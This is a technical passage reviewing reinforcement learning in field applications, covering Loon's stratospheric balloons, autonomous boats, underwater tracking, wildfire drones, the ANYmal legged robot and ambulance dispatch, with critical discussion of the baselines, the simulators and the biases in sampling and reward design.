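These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work between a language model and a low-level controller. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. For the drone, a language model might read the crew's radio messages and decide every few minutes which flank to watch, while a small policy network flies the aircraft.

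Another hybrid puts learned networks inside a planner. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead using the rules of the game, while one network output suggests moves and another rates positions. MuZero learns its model too, and TD-MPC2 does something similar for continuous movement. The planner then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

where V is a learned estimate of the return after the plan ends. A three-second plan can now avoid the valley if V rates states inside it as poor. This works only if V itself extends far enough. A crash a minute away barely counts with γ at 0.99, but with γ at 0.999 it counts for 55% of its full penalty. The policy network saves computation by suggesting promising actions. Twenty suggested plans of 30 steps take only 600 simulated steps.

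A slow planner can also serve as the teacher in teacher-student training. A POMCP teacher with the same sensors as the student gathers information before it reports, so its examples include those information-gathering actions, which a teacher that sees the whole fire doesn't need. The student learns to gather information too, using a fraction of the planner's computation.

Reinforcement learning can refine a pretrained robot model. Such models usually learn by copying demonstrations, so they get little practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Further training by trial and error provides that practice, and starting from a pretrained model makes it practical. If random movement completes a task once in a million attempts, an agent rewarded only for success has almost nothing to learn from, whereas a pretrained model that succeeds one time in five gets a reward about every five attempts.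 Engineers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so that practice on one task does not erase other skills. Zhang and colleagues suggest using programs written by coding agents as starting points in the same way.

Learning by trial and error still has the advantage in fast, precise movement that is hard to capture in rules. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DreamerV3 outperformed the written programs at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. When both approaches had only recorded data, the programs averaged 59.9 on nine walking and running tasks, while the reinforcement learning method, conservative Q-learning, averaged 80.6. The advantage also depends on a simulator good enough to practise in and an outcome that is easy to score. Even then, Tang and colleagues find that deep reinforcement learning is much more mature in some robotic applications than in others.

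A fair trial therefore compares a learned policy with the best conventional system for the same job, as Loon's engineers did with their balloons' earlier controller. In ambulance dispatch, where the software already has the road map and every vehicle's position, the conventional system to compare against is an optimisation method.

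## Environmental monitoring: balloons, boats and underwater vehicles

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew helium balloons through the stratosphere to bring internet service to remote areas. In 2020 it reported that a deep reinforcement learning agent was steering them, and this remains the best-documented case of such an agent working outdoors. The programme ended in 2021. Scientists use the same kind of balloon to study the atmosphere, and Osprey suggests in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that a balloon that can hold its position for months could monitor air quality over a city or a region of thawing permafrost.

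### Holding position in hidden winds

A Loon balloon had no propeller, so its controller had to keep it near a ground station by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. The controller could make the balloon sink by pumping in air, rise by releasing air, or stay at the same height.

The balloon could measure the wind only where it was and where it had just been, as Loon's chief technology officer explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020). For every other height it relied on weather forecasts, which were sometimes wrong. Before each decision, a statistical model called a Gaussian process used the balloon's measurements to correct the forecast. If the forecast gives a wind of 10 metres per second at 18 kilometres but the balloon measures 7, the model lowers the forecast by almost 3 metres per second at 18.1 kilometres,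 where the error is probably similar, and hardly changes it at 16 kilometres. In the public version of Loon's task, which Greaves and Castro (2022) introduced in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, the agent receives the corrected winds and a measure of their uncertainty. Together these form a rough, hand-built belief state, so the network does not have to learn one.

Loon's researchers trained their agent on historical wind data with added random noise, a form of domain randomisation. The agent planned with one set of winds and flew through a slightly different set, so it earned more reward if it allowed for forecast errors.

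The learning algorithm was a relative of DQN called quantile regression DQN (QR-DQN). Instead of a single average for each action, it predicts several points in the range of possible returns. For the point below which a fraction τ of returns should fall, the loss for a prediction q and a target z is

τ(z − q) if z is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − z) if it is below.

With τ at 0.9, predicting too low is penalized nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 90% of returns fall below it. Suppose that rising always leads to a return of 50, while sinking leads to 0 or 100 with equal probability. DQN predicts 50 for both actions, but QR-DQN can predict that only sinking has a variable return. This fuller prediction mainly helps the network learn. In its standard form, QR-DQN still chooses the action with the highest average return, so it does not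 avoid the gamble.

A safety layer could overrule the network. In the public simulator, one such rule stops the pump when the battery falls below 2.5% of capacity and allows it again above 5%. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* that the learned controller broke this power limit about 22 times per simulated two-day flight. Its reward penalized power use, but evidently not enough to make the safety layer unnecessary.

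### Flights over Peru and the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller above Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker, a conventional controller that engineers had refined for years. Neither balloon needed human help. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test, but Candido acknowledged that, with only two balloons, the difference could easily be due to luck.

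Loon then ran a longer test over the equatorial Pacific, at a place where StationSeeker usually performed very well. For 39 days, a later version of the learned controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons that had to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. The balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total, an average of about three in the air at a time. Perciatelli44 kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, overshoot it and turn back, while Perciatelli44 drifted slowly inside the permitted area.

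According to AI Business, the team's paper in *Nature* reports that the learned controller spent an average of 55.1% of the time within 50 kilometres, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of about 3.5 hours a day. AI Business does not link these averages to the Pacific flights, where the difference may have been smaller because the location suited StationSeeker.

Loon soon began using the learned controller in its normal operations, including its internet service in Kenya, as Axios reported in *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). Deployment in a working fleet is stronger evidence than a demonstration, but the performance figures all come from Loon and its research partners at Google.

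### Why the controller worked

Balloons drift slowly, so the controller had minutes to make each decision. Loon's simulator provided tens of millions of hours of practice. The company had also flown more than a million real hours, according to its *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, so engineers had plenty of data to check the simulator against. Most mistakes were tolerable. A balloon that drifted out of range interrupted service but could often return on another wind. Even the learned controller was out of range 45% of the time on average, which would be unacceptable for a drone watching a fire behind a crew. Flight engineers also monitored every balloon around the clock.

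The winds during the Pacific test probably made the task easier too. Osprey notes that a balloon can hold its position only if winds at different heights blow in different directions, and that the equatorial stratosphere provides suitable conditions for only months at a time. During the test, disturbances from higher latitudes added to the variety of winds. If both controllers flew in those winds, the comparison is still fair, but both might do worse elsewhere. *Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent for a different type of balloon that stayed in its target region about 50% of the time, with large differences between seasons and locations.

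Slow dynamics also leave time for planning. Pasetsky and colleagues argue that earlier studies dismissed planning as impractical and compared learned balloon controllers only with simple rules. They built a model predictive controller that plans 12 hours ahead and replans every 72 minutes. Each time, it generates 100 random plans and improves the most promising one using calculus. Over 10,000 simulated flights, it kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the learned controller Perciatelli44, which had the same wind information. It also broke the power limit less often, about 9 times per flight. Averaged over the flight, the planner took 0.13 seconds per step, about 120 times as long as the learned controller, but this matters little when steps are three minutes apart.

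The planner did better than the learned controller, even with a much simpler model of the balloon. It lost its lead when forecast errors grew to about three times their normal size. The planner treats its estimate of the wind as correct, so when the estimate is wrong, it follows detailed plans based on winds that do not exist. The learned controller's inputs cap extreme wind speeds, which may have kept it from overreacting.

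The planner has flown only in simulation. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that Perciatelli44 did worse because its network was too limited or had not trained enough. The change of simulator may also have hurt its performance, since it trained in Loon's private simulator and was tested in the public one, with artificially generated winds. Still, Perciatelli44 did not show that the task required reinforcement learning by beating StationSeeker.

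The balloon in *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation*, from the Swiss university EPFL's research archive, had to reach a target instead of hovering near one. Its SAC policy used local wind measurements and a weather forecast to choose a height. After testing it in simulation, the researchers flew it in artificial wind inside a space 3.5 metres across, where its median distance from the target was 23 centimetres over 30 trials. In six outdoor flights of about 10 kilometres, it came within 360 metres of the target on average. That is close enough for many atmospheric measurements, but one of the six flights could have missed by much more than the average.

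### A boat with slower motors than its simulator

Boats have to react faster than balloons, so errors in the simulated motors matter more. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO policy to steer a small twin-hulled boat over floating waste. The boat becomes heavier and harder to turn as its net fills, so they varied its drag, balance and motor strength during training. They also added random pushes to represent wind and currents.

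On the water, the researchers attached a weight and a net of bottles to one side of the boat and compared the learned policy with a model predictive controller. The load increased the learned policy's travel time by 14% and the controller's by 15%. The learned policy was faster with and without the load, and it followed straighter paths. The load raised its energy use by 27% and the controller's by 9%, which left the two using about the same amount. The controller relied on a simplified model of drag, so a better model might have reduced the learned policy's advantage.

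When a target was close by and off to one side, the boat had to turn almost on the spot, and the learned policy overshot much more often than in simulation. The cause could have been the water, the boat's inertia or its motors, and the researchers could not tell which from field data alone. They eventually connected an oscilloscope to the electronics and found that a microcontroller was limiting how quickly motor commands could change. Going from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds, and the simulator had left this delay out.

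In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) measured the effect by training one policy with the limit in the simulator and one without it. They ran 210 trials in a second simulator and repeated them on the water with the same targets and disturbances. A trial succeeded if the boat came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first pass. The table shows five of the 14 conditions, with 15 trials each in simulation and on the water. Motor effort is the sum of the motor commands per metre of distance to the target.

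| Training and test condition | Success in simulation | Success on the water | Motor effort on the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit included, no disturbance | 100% | 100% | 32.9 |
| Limit included, right motor at half strength | 100% | 93% | 53.1 |
| Limit included, weak motor, uneven load and noisy target position | 100% | 100% | 54.9 |
| Limit left out | 93% | 73% | 64.4 |
| Limit left out, position readings 0.1 seconds late | 67% | 60% | 64.0 |

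The policy that trained with the limit missed one target in 180 trials on the water, and the boat then turned round and reached it. Late position readings did not worsen its performance. The other policy had also trained with randomised motor strength, but this did not prepare it for motors that responded slowly. The second simulator revealed part of the problem only because the researchers had already found the limit and added it to the simulator.

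These trials tested steering more than vision, because software supplied the target positions and simulated camera errors. In separate demonstrations, the boat used a real camera to search for and collect waste in areas of up to 450 square metres.

### Tracking animals and tracing plumes

Marine biologists often follow animals with acoustic tags, which let a vehicle measure its distance from the animal but not the direction. One distance places the animal somewhere on a circle around the vehicle. Suppose the animal is 300 metres ahead and 400 metres to the left, so it is 500 metres away. An animal 300 metres ahead and 400 metres to the right would be at the same distance, and the two distances would stay equal for as long as the vehicle kept going straight. The vehicle has to turn to find out which side the animal is on.

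Masmitjà and colleagues trained agents to choose such paths and published the results in *Science Robotics* in 2023. The agents' software estimated the target's position from the series of distances, in some versions using a set of particles, as POMCP does. The researchers tested the policies in a Spanish harbour and in Monterey Bay, California. UPC, one of the universities involved, reported in a summary, *Reinforcement learning helps underwater robots to locate and track objects* (2023), that the policies matched conventional methods and sometimes did better.

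*Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Underwater Target Tracking*, a data page, records more than 15 hours of sea trials. In Monterey Bay, a surface vehicle followed an underwater drone for several hours and more than 2.5 kilometres, according to *New algorithms enable the use of adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. A frightened or diving animal might be harder to follow than a drone. Many of the vehicles had processors too weak for standard machine learning software, so the researchers had to rewrite the network using basic mathematical operations.

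Tracing a leak or a smell to its source is harder because turbulence breaks the plume into patches. *Chasing Ghosts* (2026) describes a drone that learned in simulation to find the source of an odour and then did so in a 200-square-metre indoor area. Indoor air is calmer than most outdoor air, so the result does not show how the drone would perform in shifting wind.

*Merging Reaction to Cognition* (2026) tested a method outdoors that combines a belief about the source's position with quick reactions to new readings. The method is not described as reinforcement learning, but it is a useful baseline for learned agents. It found the source in six of seven field trials. In the seventh, the belief settled on a point 8.5 metres from the source. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 99.6%.

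### When the agent decides what to measure

Most of these tests scored navigation, such as whether a vehicle reached its target or stayed near it. A monitoring agent also decides where to measure, so it can navigate perfectly and still produce a misleading record. This failure is harder to notice than a sunken boat, because operators may never learn that toxic algae were growing in a part of the bay the boat didn't visit.

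Suppose a bay consists of 100 equal squares, and a boat can take 20 readings a day of chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae the water contains. The ten squares near a river mouth contain 50 micrograms per litre and the other 90 contain 5, so the true average is 9.5. An agent that earns reward for high readings takes 16 of them near the river mouth and the other four on its way home. The average of its readings is

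(16 × 50 + 4 × 5) / 20 = 41,

more than four times the true value. A fixed survey of every fifth square, with two readings near the river mouth and 18 elsewhere, gives the correct average of 9.5.

The agent's choice is better for studying the river mouth. If individual readings there vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 16 readings has a standard error of 5, while the average of two has a standard error of 14. *Chasing Ghosts* similarly notes that a drone on a fixed flight pattern has to cover a large area before anyone can locate the source of a gas leak.

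An analyst can correct the agent's average by weighting each area by its size, since 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. But weighting can't make up for squares that the boat never visits. Suppose a new bloom covers five squares at the far end of the bay. The agent always takes the same route home, so it will never find the bloom. Mapping software that fills gaps using the nearest readings will show clean water there, and the map will look complete. Retraining the agent on its own records will strengthen its tendency to avoid the far end.

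The remedy is to reserve some readings that the agent cannot redirect. If four of the 20 daily readings go to squares drawn at random from the whole bay, the chance of finding the bloom is 19% on any one day and 88% within ten days. Using all 20 readings this way would raise the daily chance to 68%, but would leave an average of two readings for the river mouth. Analysts can also use the reserved readings alone to get an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole bay. The standard error of that estimate in the original example, before the bloom, is about 7 after one day and 2 after ten.

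Fixed sites are better for measuring trends, because a change in the readings cannot come from the boat measuring in different places. But a fixed survey can repeatedly miss a small leak between its sites, so a monitoring programme may need both fixed and random samples. If bad weather or a low battery prevents a reserved reading, the record should show it as missing, or the map may again show clean water where nobody measured.

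A reading of zero may not mean there is no leak. In the outdoor trials in *Merging Reaction to Cognition*, the sensor sometimes detected the plume from more than 30 metres away and sometimes lost it much closer to the source. A single pass 20 metres from a leak could therefore miss it, so the record should include the wind or current and the distance at which the sensor could have detected a leak.

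Measurements can also be biased when the agent's reward has nothing to do with them. Osprey explains that station-keeping balloons within the target area tend to fly at heights with light winds, which help them stay there. If such a balloon carried air-quality sensors, it would collect more data from calm layers of air than from windy ones. Its record could then misrepresent the air over the station even if the balloon never left the target area. Scheduled climbs and descents through the full range of heights would reduce this bias, but the balloon would use some battery power and spend less time in range.

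## Emergency response: wildfire drones, rescue robots and ambulance dispatch

Agents have less time to correct a mistake in an emergency than on a balloon flight, because a fire crew or a patient may have only minutes. Researchers have trained agents to follow wildfires, walk through tunnels and choose which ambulance to send. Only the walking controller has been used much outside simulation.

### Wildfire agents in simulation

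In *FIRE-VLM*, Webb, Habibpour and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent to fly a drone that finds a wildfire and keeps it in view. Their simulator uses real terrain and vegetation maps, spreads the fire according to wind, slope and fuel, and adds smoke that can hide the flames. The drone has one camera pointing straight down and another tilted at 45 degrees. At each step it hovers or moves in one of six directions.

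The main novelty is in the reward. A pretrained model called CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, compares the tilted camera's view with the phrase "an aerial image of an active wildfire with smoke plumes". If φ is the rescaled match, the agent receives

γφₜ − φₜ₋₁

so it gains when the view becomes more fire-like and loses when it becomes less so. A reward of this form speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The agent also gets a small bonus for moving towards the quarter of the downward image that best matches the phrase, and that bonus has no such guarantee. The wording of the phrase matters too. When the researchers used only the word "wildfire", CLIP tended to respond to sunlit ground.

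Starting 100 metres from the fire, the full version found it in 108 steps on average and kept it in view for 97% of the episode. A basic PPO agent took 574 steps and kept it in view for 86%. Starting 1 kilometre away, the basic agent did not find the fire in any of five runs. The full version found it after an average of 2,183 of the 4,000 steps and had it in view 43% of the time. Webb and colleagues write that versions using CLIP with only one camera also failed at this distance, but their reported averages suggest that each found the fire in one run out of five.

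The basic agent was a weak baseline. According to the published formulas, its only incentive to find the fire was that its energy-use penalty stopped once the fire appeared in the downward camera, while the agent it was compared with had guidance on what to look for. Webb and colleagues left simple search patterns, such as flying in a spiral, for future work, so it is unknown whether the learned policy beats them. They also describe detection as up to six times faster, although the largest ratio in their results is about 5.5.

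Apart from its previous position, the agent's network receives only current readings, so if smoke covers the fire front, the agent has no record of where the flames were a minute ago. The "high wind" test used a crosswind of 5 metres per second, which is a gentle breeze on the Beaufort scale. The full version kept the fire in view 97% of the time in this test, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform in the winds that drive the most destructive fires.

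In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, Chandra and Ng (2026) trained two drones to explore together in a much simpler world, a box of 20 by 10 by 10 units in which each fire is a vertical cylinder as tall as the box. The drones receive the coordinates of visible fires, so they don't have to recognise fires in images. The six scenarios include a single fire, a line of eight fires and an impassable wall of flame.

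Chandra and Ng report a success rate of 100% late in a single training run. An episode counted as a success if a drone survived 300 steps without a crash and detected a fire. Finding one fire is an easy standard when there are several, and the success rate doesn't account for missed fires, which a fire commander would want to know about. In separate tests of the trained policies, the drones saw an average of about 3.1 fires in what appears to be the eight-fire scenario, and about 2.5 in the one with five fires at random positions.

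Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, studied firefighting aircraft instead of scouts. They set the temperature, humidity and wind speed to match the January 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Two large tankers set out an hour after the fire starts. Every ten minutes, a PPO agent gives each tanker one of 24 tactics, which specify what to protect, how to follow that target and whether to attack the flames directly or build a line ahead of them.

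The score starts at 1 and falls with burnt area, deaths, costs and emissions, and by a further full point if the fire leaves the region. Over the last 1,000 of 3,000 training simulations, the agent averaged 0.911, while randomly chosen tactics averaged 0.755. Random tactics had a median of 0.888, well above their mean, which suggests that a few very low scores pulled the mean down. Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from letting fewer fires escape, but the researchers did not report escapes separately.

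Random tactics are also a weak baseline, since commanders don't change plans at random every ten minutes. A better baseline would be the best single tactic, used by both tankers throughout. To find it, 3,000 simulations would be enough to try each of the 24 tactics 125 times.

The score counts each of the four kinds of damage as a share of the maximum possible and weights them equally. The maximum number of deaths is the region's entire population, so in a region of 20,000 people and 100 square kilometres, one death would lower the score only as much as half a hectare of burnt ground. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the formula notional, but an agent trained on it would learn to trade off damage according to those weights.

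The three simulators leave out different things.

| | Webb and colleagues | Chandra and Ng | Çetinkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Hides flames from the cameras | None | No effect, since the agent always knows where the fire is |
| Fire behaviour | Depends on terrain, fuel and wind | Cylinders, with no wind or terrain | Depends on fuel and weather, with wind direction drawn at random |
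| Position readings | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Radio links | Not needed for one drone | Never fail or lag | Never fail or lag |
| Other aircraft | None | Only the other drone | Only the other tanker |
| Tests outside simulation | None | None | None |

The random wind direction in the tanker study matters because southern California's worst fires usually spread under dry winds that blow from the desert towards the sea for hours or days. An agent that trains with winds from every direction gets little practice with a fire that keeps spreading in one direction. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that real information arrives late and is sometimes wrong, especially when visibility is low. But the simulator gives the agent the fire's location, and not knowing that location was the whole difficulty in the road example.

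### What fire services flew in 2026

Drones are already routine in American firefighting. Hossain (2026), in *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*, reports that federal agencies use them to map fires, find hot spots and ignite prescribed burns. Infrared cameras are especially useful after the main fire has passed. Firefighters once checked burnt ground by hand, sometimes for days, but a supervisor can now use a heat map to send them only to the hot spots, according to Route Fifty's *How drones and AI are changing the way we fight wildfires* (2025). The US Forest Service uses drones to start prescribed burns from the air, which saves crews from carrying heavy gear across steep ground. In all this work, people decide how to act on the images.

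Drones that put fires out are at an earlier stage. The Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado has bought five from the company Seneca. Together they can carry at least 500 gallons of foam. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Aspen expected to have them in service that summer, and that another department, San Bernardino County Fire, called the aircraft semi-autonomous. By November, the launch had moved to 2027 at the earliest, according to NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026). Seneca's drones had worked only on prescribed burns in California, with company staff helping.

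The US aviation regulator allows Aspen to fly its drones no higher than 200 feet (61 metres), away from populated areas, and only where someone can see them at all times. A crew that wants to send one behind a ridge needs a person on the ridge or beyond it. Webb and colleagues' simulated drone was not penalised for altitude below 400 metres, and it searched for a distant fire with nobody watching. A policy trained that way would need retraining, or at least new tests, before it could control a drone under Aspen's rules.

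Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years' experience, told NPR that the drones might help at night, when crewed aircraft often stay on the ground, but that Seneca had not shown any results. Prescribed burns are a limited test because crews choose calm weather for them. Baydemir (2026), a review of technology for detecting and fighting wildfires, also lists unrealistic controlled burns as a weakness of existing tests. It reports that infrared cameras generally see through smoke better than ordinary cameras, the only kind the agent in *FIRE-VLM* had.

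The most demanding public test took place in Alaska in June 2026, at the finals of the XPRIZE Wildfire competition. Each team had eight hours to deal with up to three controlled fires hidden in an area of 1,000 square kilometres. According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, a system had ten minutes to find and extinguish a fire without human help, and had to ignore decoys such as a barbecue. If the area were a square, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would need almost 19 minutes to get from the centre to a corner.

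The finalists therefore relied heavily on sensors that were already monitoring the area. As XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes, Dryad Networks placed solar-powered gas sensors among the trees to detect a fire while it was still smouldering. AURA Foresight put cameras on raised platforms, combined the directions from several cameras to estimate the fire's position, and sent a drone with a thermal camera to check. Anduril combined an infrared tower with aircraft that scanned from above. These designs reduce partial observability by adding sensors, so the software has less to infer.

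The task was still hard. Of the 29 teams that qualified for this part of the competition, three remained when testing began. Anduril missed its first two test fires. It later received $2.2 million, but no team won the grand prize. XPRIZE (2026) awarded a total of $4.55 million from an $11 million competition that also covered detection from space.

No public account of these systems says that they use reinforcement learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aspen Fire acquires autonomous wildfire suppression system from Seneca* (2026) lists AI, computer vision and feedback from operations, and XPRIZE describes image recognition, sensor fusion and software that coordinates the drones. Companies seldom publish how they train their software, so some part of these systems may use reinforcement learning. But until someone shows that a learned policy controlled the drones, their successes and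 failures are not evidence about learned policies.

The simulators leave out other aircraft, which is a serious omission. In July 2026 a drone hit a police helicopter during a brush fire in Los Angeles and temporarily grounded it (FireRescue1, *Drone strikes LAPD helicopter during Calif. brush fire*, 2026). Officials at wildfires in Washington state counted 26 drone incursions in one day, four of them directly into the path of firefighting aircraft (Roebuck, *Civilian drones ground aircraft battling Wash. wildfires*, 2026). A fire service's own drone has to avoid both crewed aircraft and other people's drones that broadcast no flight plan. If it forces an air tanker to turn back, the harm could outweigh the value of its pictures.

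### A walking robot that weighs sight against touch

Reinforcement learning has a stronger record in controlling how rescue robots move. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A robot that senses terrain only by touch climbs slowly because it has to hit a step before it can respond. Cameras and laser scanners let a robot plan each footstep, but their data can be misleading because tall grass looks like a solid block and deep snow looks like firm ground.

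The researchers used teacher-student training. The teacher learned with PPO in simulation and received the exact shape of the terrain, the friction under each foot and data on any outside push. The student received only the positions and speeds of its joints, the motion of its body and an estimated height map of the ground around each foot. The simulator sometimes added small errors to this map, sometimes shifted the whole map and sometimes made it useless.

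The student combines the two sources of information as follows:

b = m + α × v

The vector v contains features computed from the height map, and m is an estimate from a recurrent network that processes the leg sensor readings and the map over time. The network also computes α, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each visual feature gets through. If the map shows firm ground but the robot's foot sinks 20 centimetres into snow, the sensor readings no longer match the map, so α can fall and the robot then relies mostly on its leg sensors. When the readings match the map again, α can rise.

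During training, the student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from b. This made b more likely to work as an approximate belief state, as well as a means of copying the teacher.

On a mountain path near Zurich, the robot completed a 2.2-kilometre hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner gave for a person. The controller was also used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency in which robots searched tunnels, an underground urban setting and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins of survivors. In the 2021 final, four ANYmal robots from a team called CERBERUS walked more than 1,700 metres through dust, fog and darkness without a fall. This record is impressive but covers a short distance. If falls happen at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval from that distance alone still extends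 to about 2.2 falls per kilometre.

CERBERUS's learned controller only turned a desired direction and speed into leg movements. Separate software built the map, tracked the robots' positions and planned where to explore. Another network, trained on labelled pictures, recognised the objects, and a human supervised the mission and submitted the reports. The team found 23 of 40 objects, the same number as the runner-up, and won on a tie-break. The result is good evidence for learned walking but provides little evidence about learned search.

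The researchers noted that the controller could not free a leg from a narrow hole or climb a high ledge, because these movements are very different from walking. It also did not learn to test uncertain ground with a foot before putting weight on it, because its teacher never needed to.

Later work uses networks for more of the robot's decisions. In *ANYmal parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2024) trained separate policies for walking, jumping, climbing and crouching, and another policy to choose among them and steer. The robot crossed a series of real obstacles at up to 2 metres per second. These skills would help in a collapsed building, but the course was made of solid boxes, which do not shift under the robot's weight as rubble can.

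### Choosing which ambulance to send

The decisions in ambulance dispatch are easy to list, and they require no robot movement or camera input. The agent makes a decision whenever a call comes in or an ambulance becomes free. The state includes the time, the position and status of every ambulance, and the location and urgency of every waiting call. The action is to send a particular ambulance to a call or move a free one to a particular station. The reward might be the negative of the response time, or −1 for each arrival later than a target time.

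Because decisions come at irregular times, the Bellman equation discounts by the time that actually passes:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + e^(−βτ) max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here τ is the time until the next decision and β sets how quickly later rewards lose value. The model is an MDP only if the dispatcher knows the state. A caller may give the wrong street or describe a heart attack as indigestion, which makes the problem a POMDP.

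The usual rule of sending the nearest free ambulance may not be best. Suppose two stations have one ambulance each. Each ambulance reaches calls in its own district in 3 minutes and calls in the other in 12. A call comes from between the districts, 4 minutes from ambulance A and 6 minutes from ambulance B. While the chosen ambulance is busy, there is a 40% chance of another call in A's district and a 10% chance of one in B's. Sending A adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 minutes to the expected wait for a later call. Sending B adds only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 minutes to that wait and 2 minutes to the current one, or 2.9 in total, so B is the better choice.

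Researchers exploited this long before deep networks became common. In *Solving the dynamic ambulance relocation and dispatching problem using approximate dynamic programming*, Schmid (2012) used repeated simulation to learn the value of different situations, a method close to reinforcement learning that does not need a deep network. In tests on data from Vienna, it cut the average response time from 4.60 to 4.01 minutes, about 13%.

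Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2017), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, tried instead to reduce the share of late arrivals. In a simulation of a large Dutch region, their rule cut that share by 18% compared with sending the nearest ambulance, but it made the average response 37% slower, and they did not recommend it for practical use. The choice of objective matters because a service that reported only late arrivals would count this change as an improvement.

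Another study by Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (2017), compared dispatch rules with the best possible decisions of a dispatcher who knew every future call. Sending the nearest ambulance produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as this ideal, and a better rule produced about 1.9 times as many. No real dispatcher can reach the ideal, but comparing a policy with it shows how far the policy is from a known limit, which a comparison with random choices does not.

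### Learned dispatchers

Ji, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Dynamic Redeployment System for Mobile Ambulances*, trained an agent to decide where an ambulance should wait after it finishes a job. A network scores each station based on factors such as how many ambulances are already nearby and how many calls are likely, and the ambulance goes to the station with the highest score. In experiments with real-world data, this cut the average time to reach a patient by about 100 seconds, or 20%, compared with other methods, and raised the share of patients reached within ten minutes from 78.6% to 83.8%. These results come from simulated responses to recorded demand, and they assume that traffic and crews would have behaved the same way if the ambulances had been elsewhere.

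*OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) reports that an agent trained in a simulator with data from Rivers State, Nigeria, chose the optimal responder in all 500 new test incidents. "Optimal" means best according to the simulator and its precomputed table of travel times. If a flooded road makes the table wrong, the agent can match the table perfectly and still send the wrong ambulance.

The task may also have been easy, because the agent's input included information about how far each choice fell short of the best one. A short program that picked the choice with the smallest shortfall might have scored 100% too, and would be a useful baseline, as would the nearest-ambulance rule. The test incidents came from the same simulator as the training incidents, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would perform under distribution shift.

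None of these studies used its policy to control real ambulances. That caution is reasonable, and the EU's AI Act classes emergency dispatch as a high-risk use. The closest evidence from live calls concerns a narrower task and does not involve reinforcement learning. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

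The software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own, but its alerts did not clearly improve dispatchers' performance. A dispatcher may already suspect a cardiac arrest or may doubt the alert. The benefit of a better recommendation therefore depends on how people respond to it, and a simulation that carries out every recommendation cannot measure that response.

### Why emergencies are hard to learn from

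The most serious emergencies are the rarest in the data. Suppose an ambulance service receives 100,000 calls a year and has two major accidents with 50 casualties each. Ten years of records contain a million calls but only 20 such accidents. If an agent learns a habit that saves 5 seconds on every ordinary call but delays help by ten minutes for each casualty of a major accident, the habit saves about 5 million seconds in total and adds 600,000. Training the agent to reduce average response time therefore favours the habit, even though it delays help for the 1,000 people who most need it. Engineers can simulate more major accidents, but they have to invent most of the details.

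Demand and road conditions also change together. An ice storm, for example, causes falls and crashes and blocks roads. Suppose one day in 20 is exceptionally busy, one day in 20 has many blocked roads, and half of the busy days also have many blocked roads. The two then coincide on one day in 40. A simulator that draws them independently will combine them on one day in 400, a tenth as often. Domain randomisation can therefore include both conditions and still give the agent too little practice with the combination.

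Dispatch records can make calls look clearer than they were. Someone may correct the record after a hospital confirms that a patient reported as having "fainted" was in cardiac arrest. An agent trained on the corrected record learns to act on information that no dispatcher had at the time. To avoid this, engineers need to give the agent the call as it first came in, including its errors, and use the later diagnosis only to calculate the reward.

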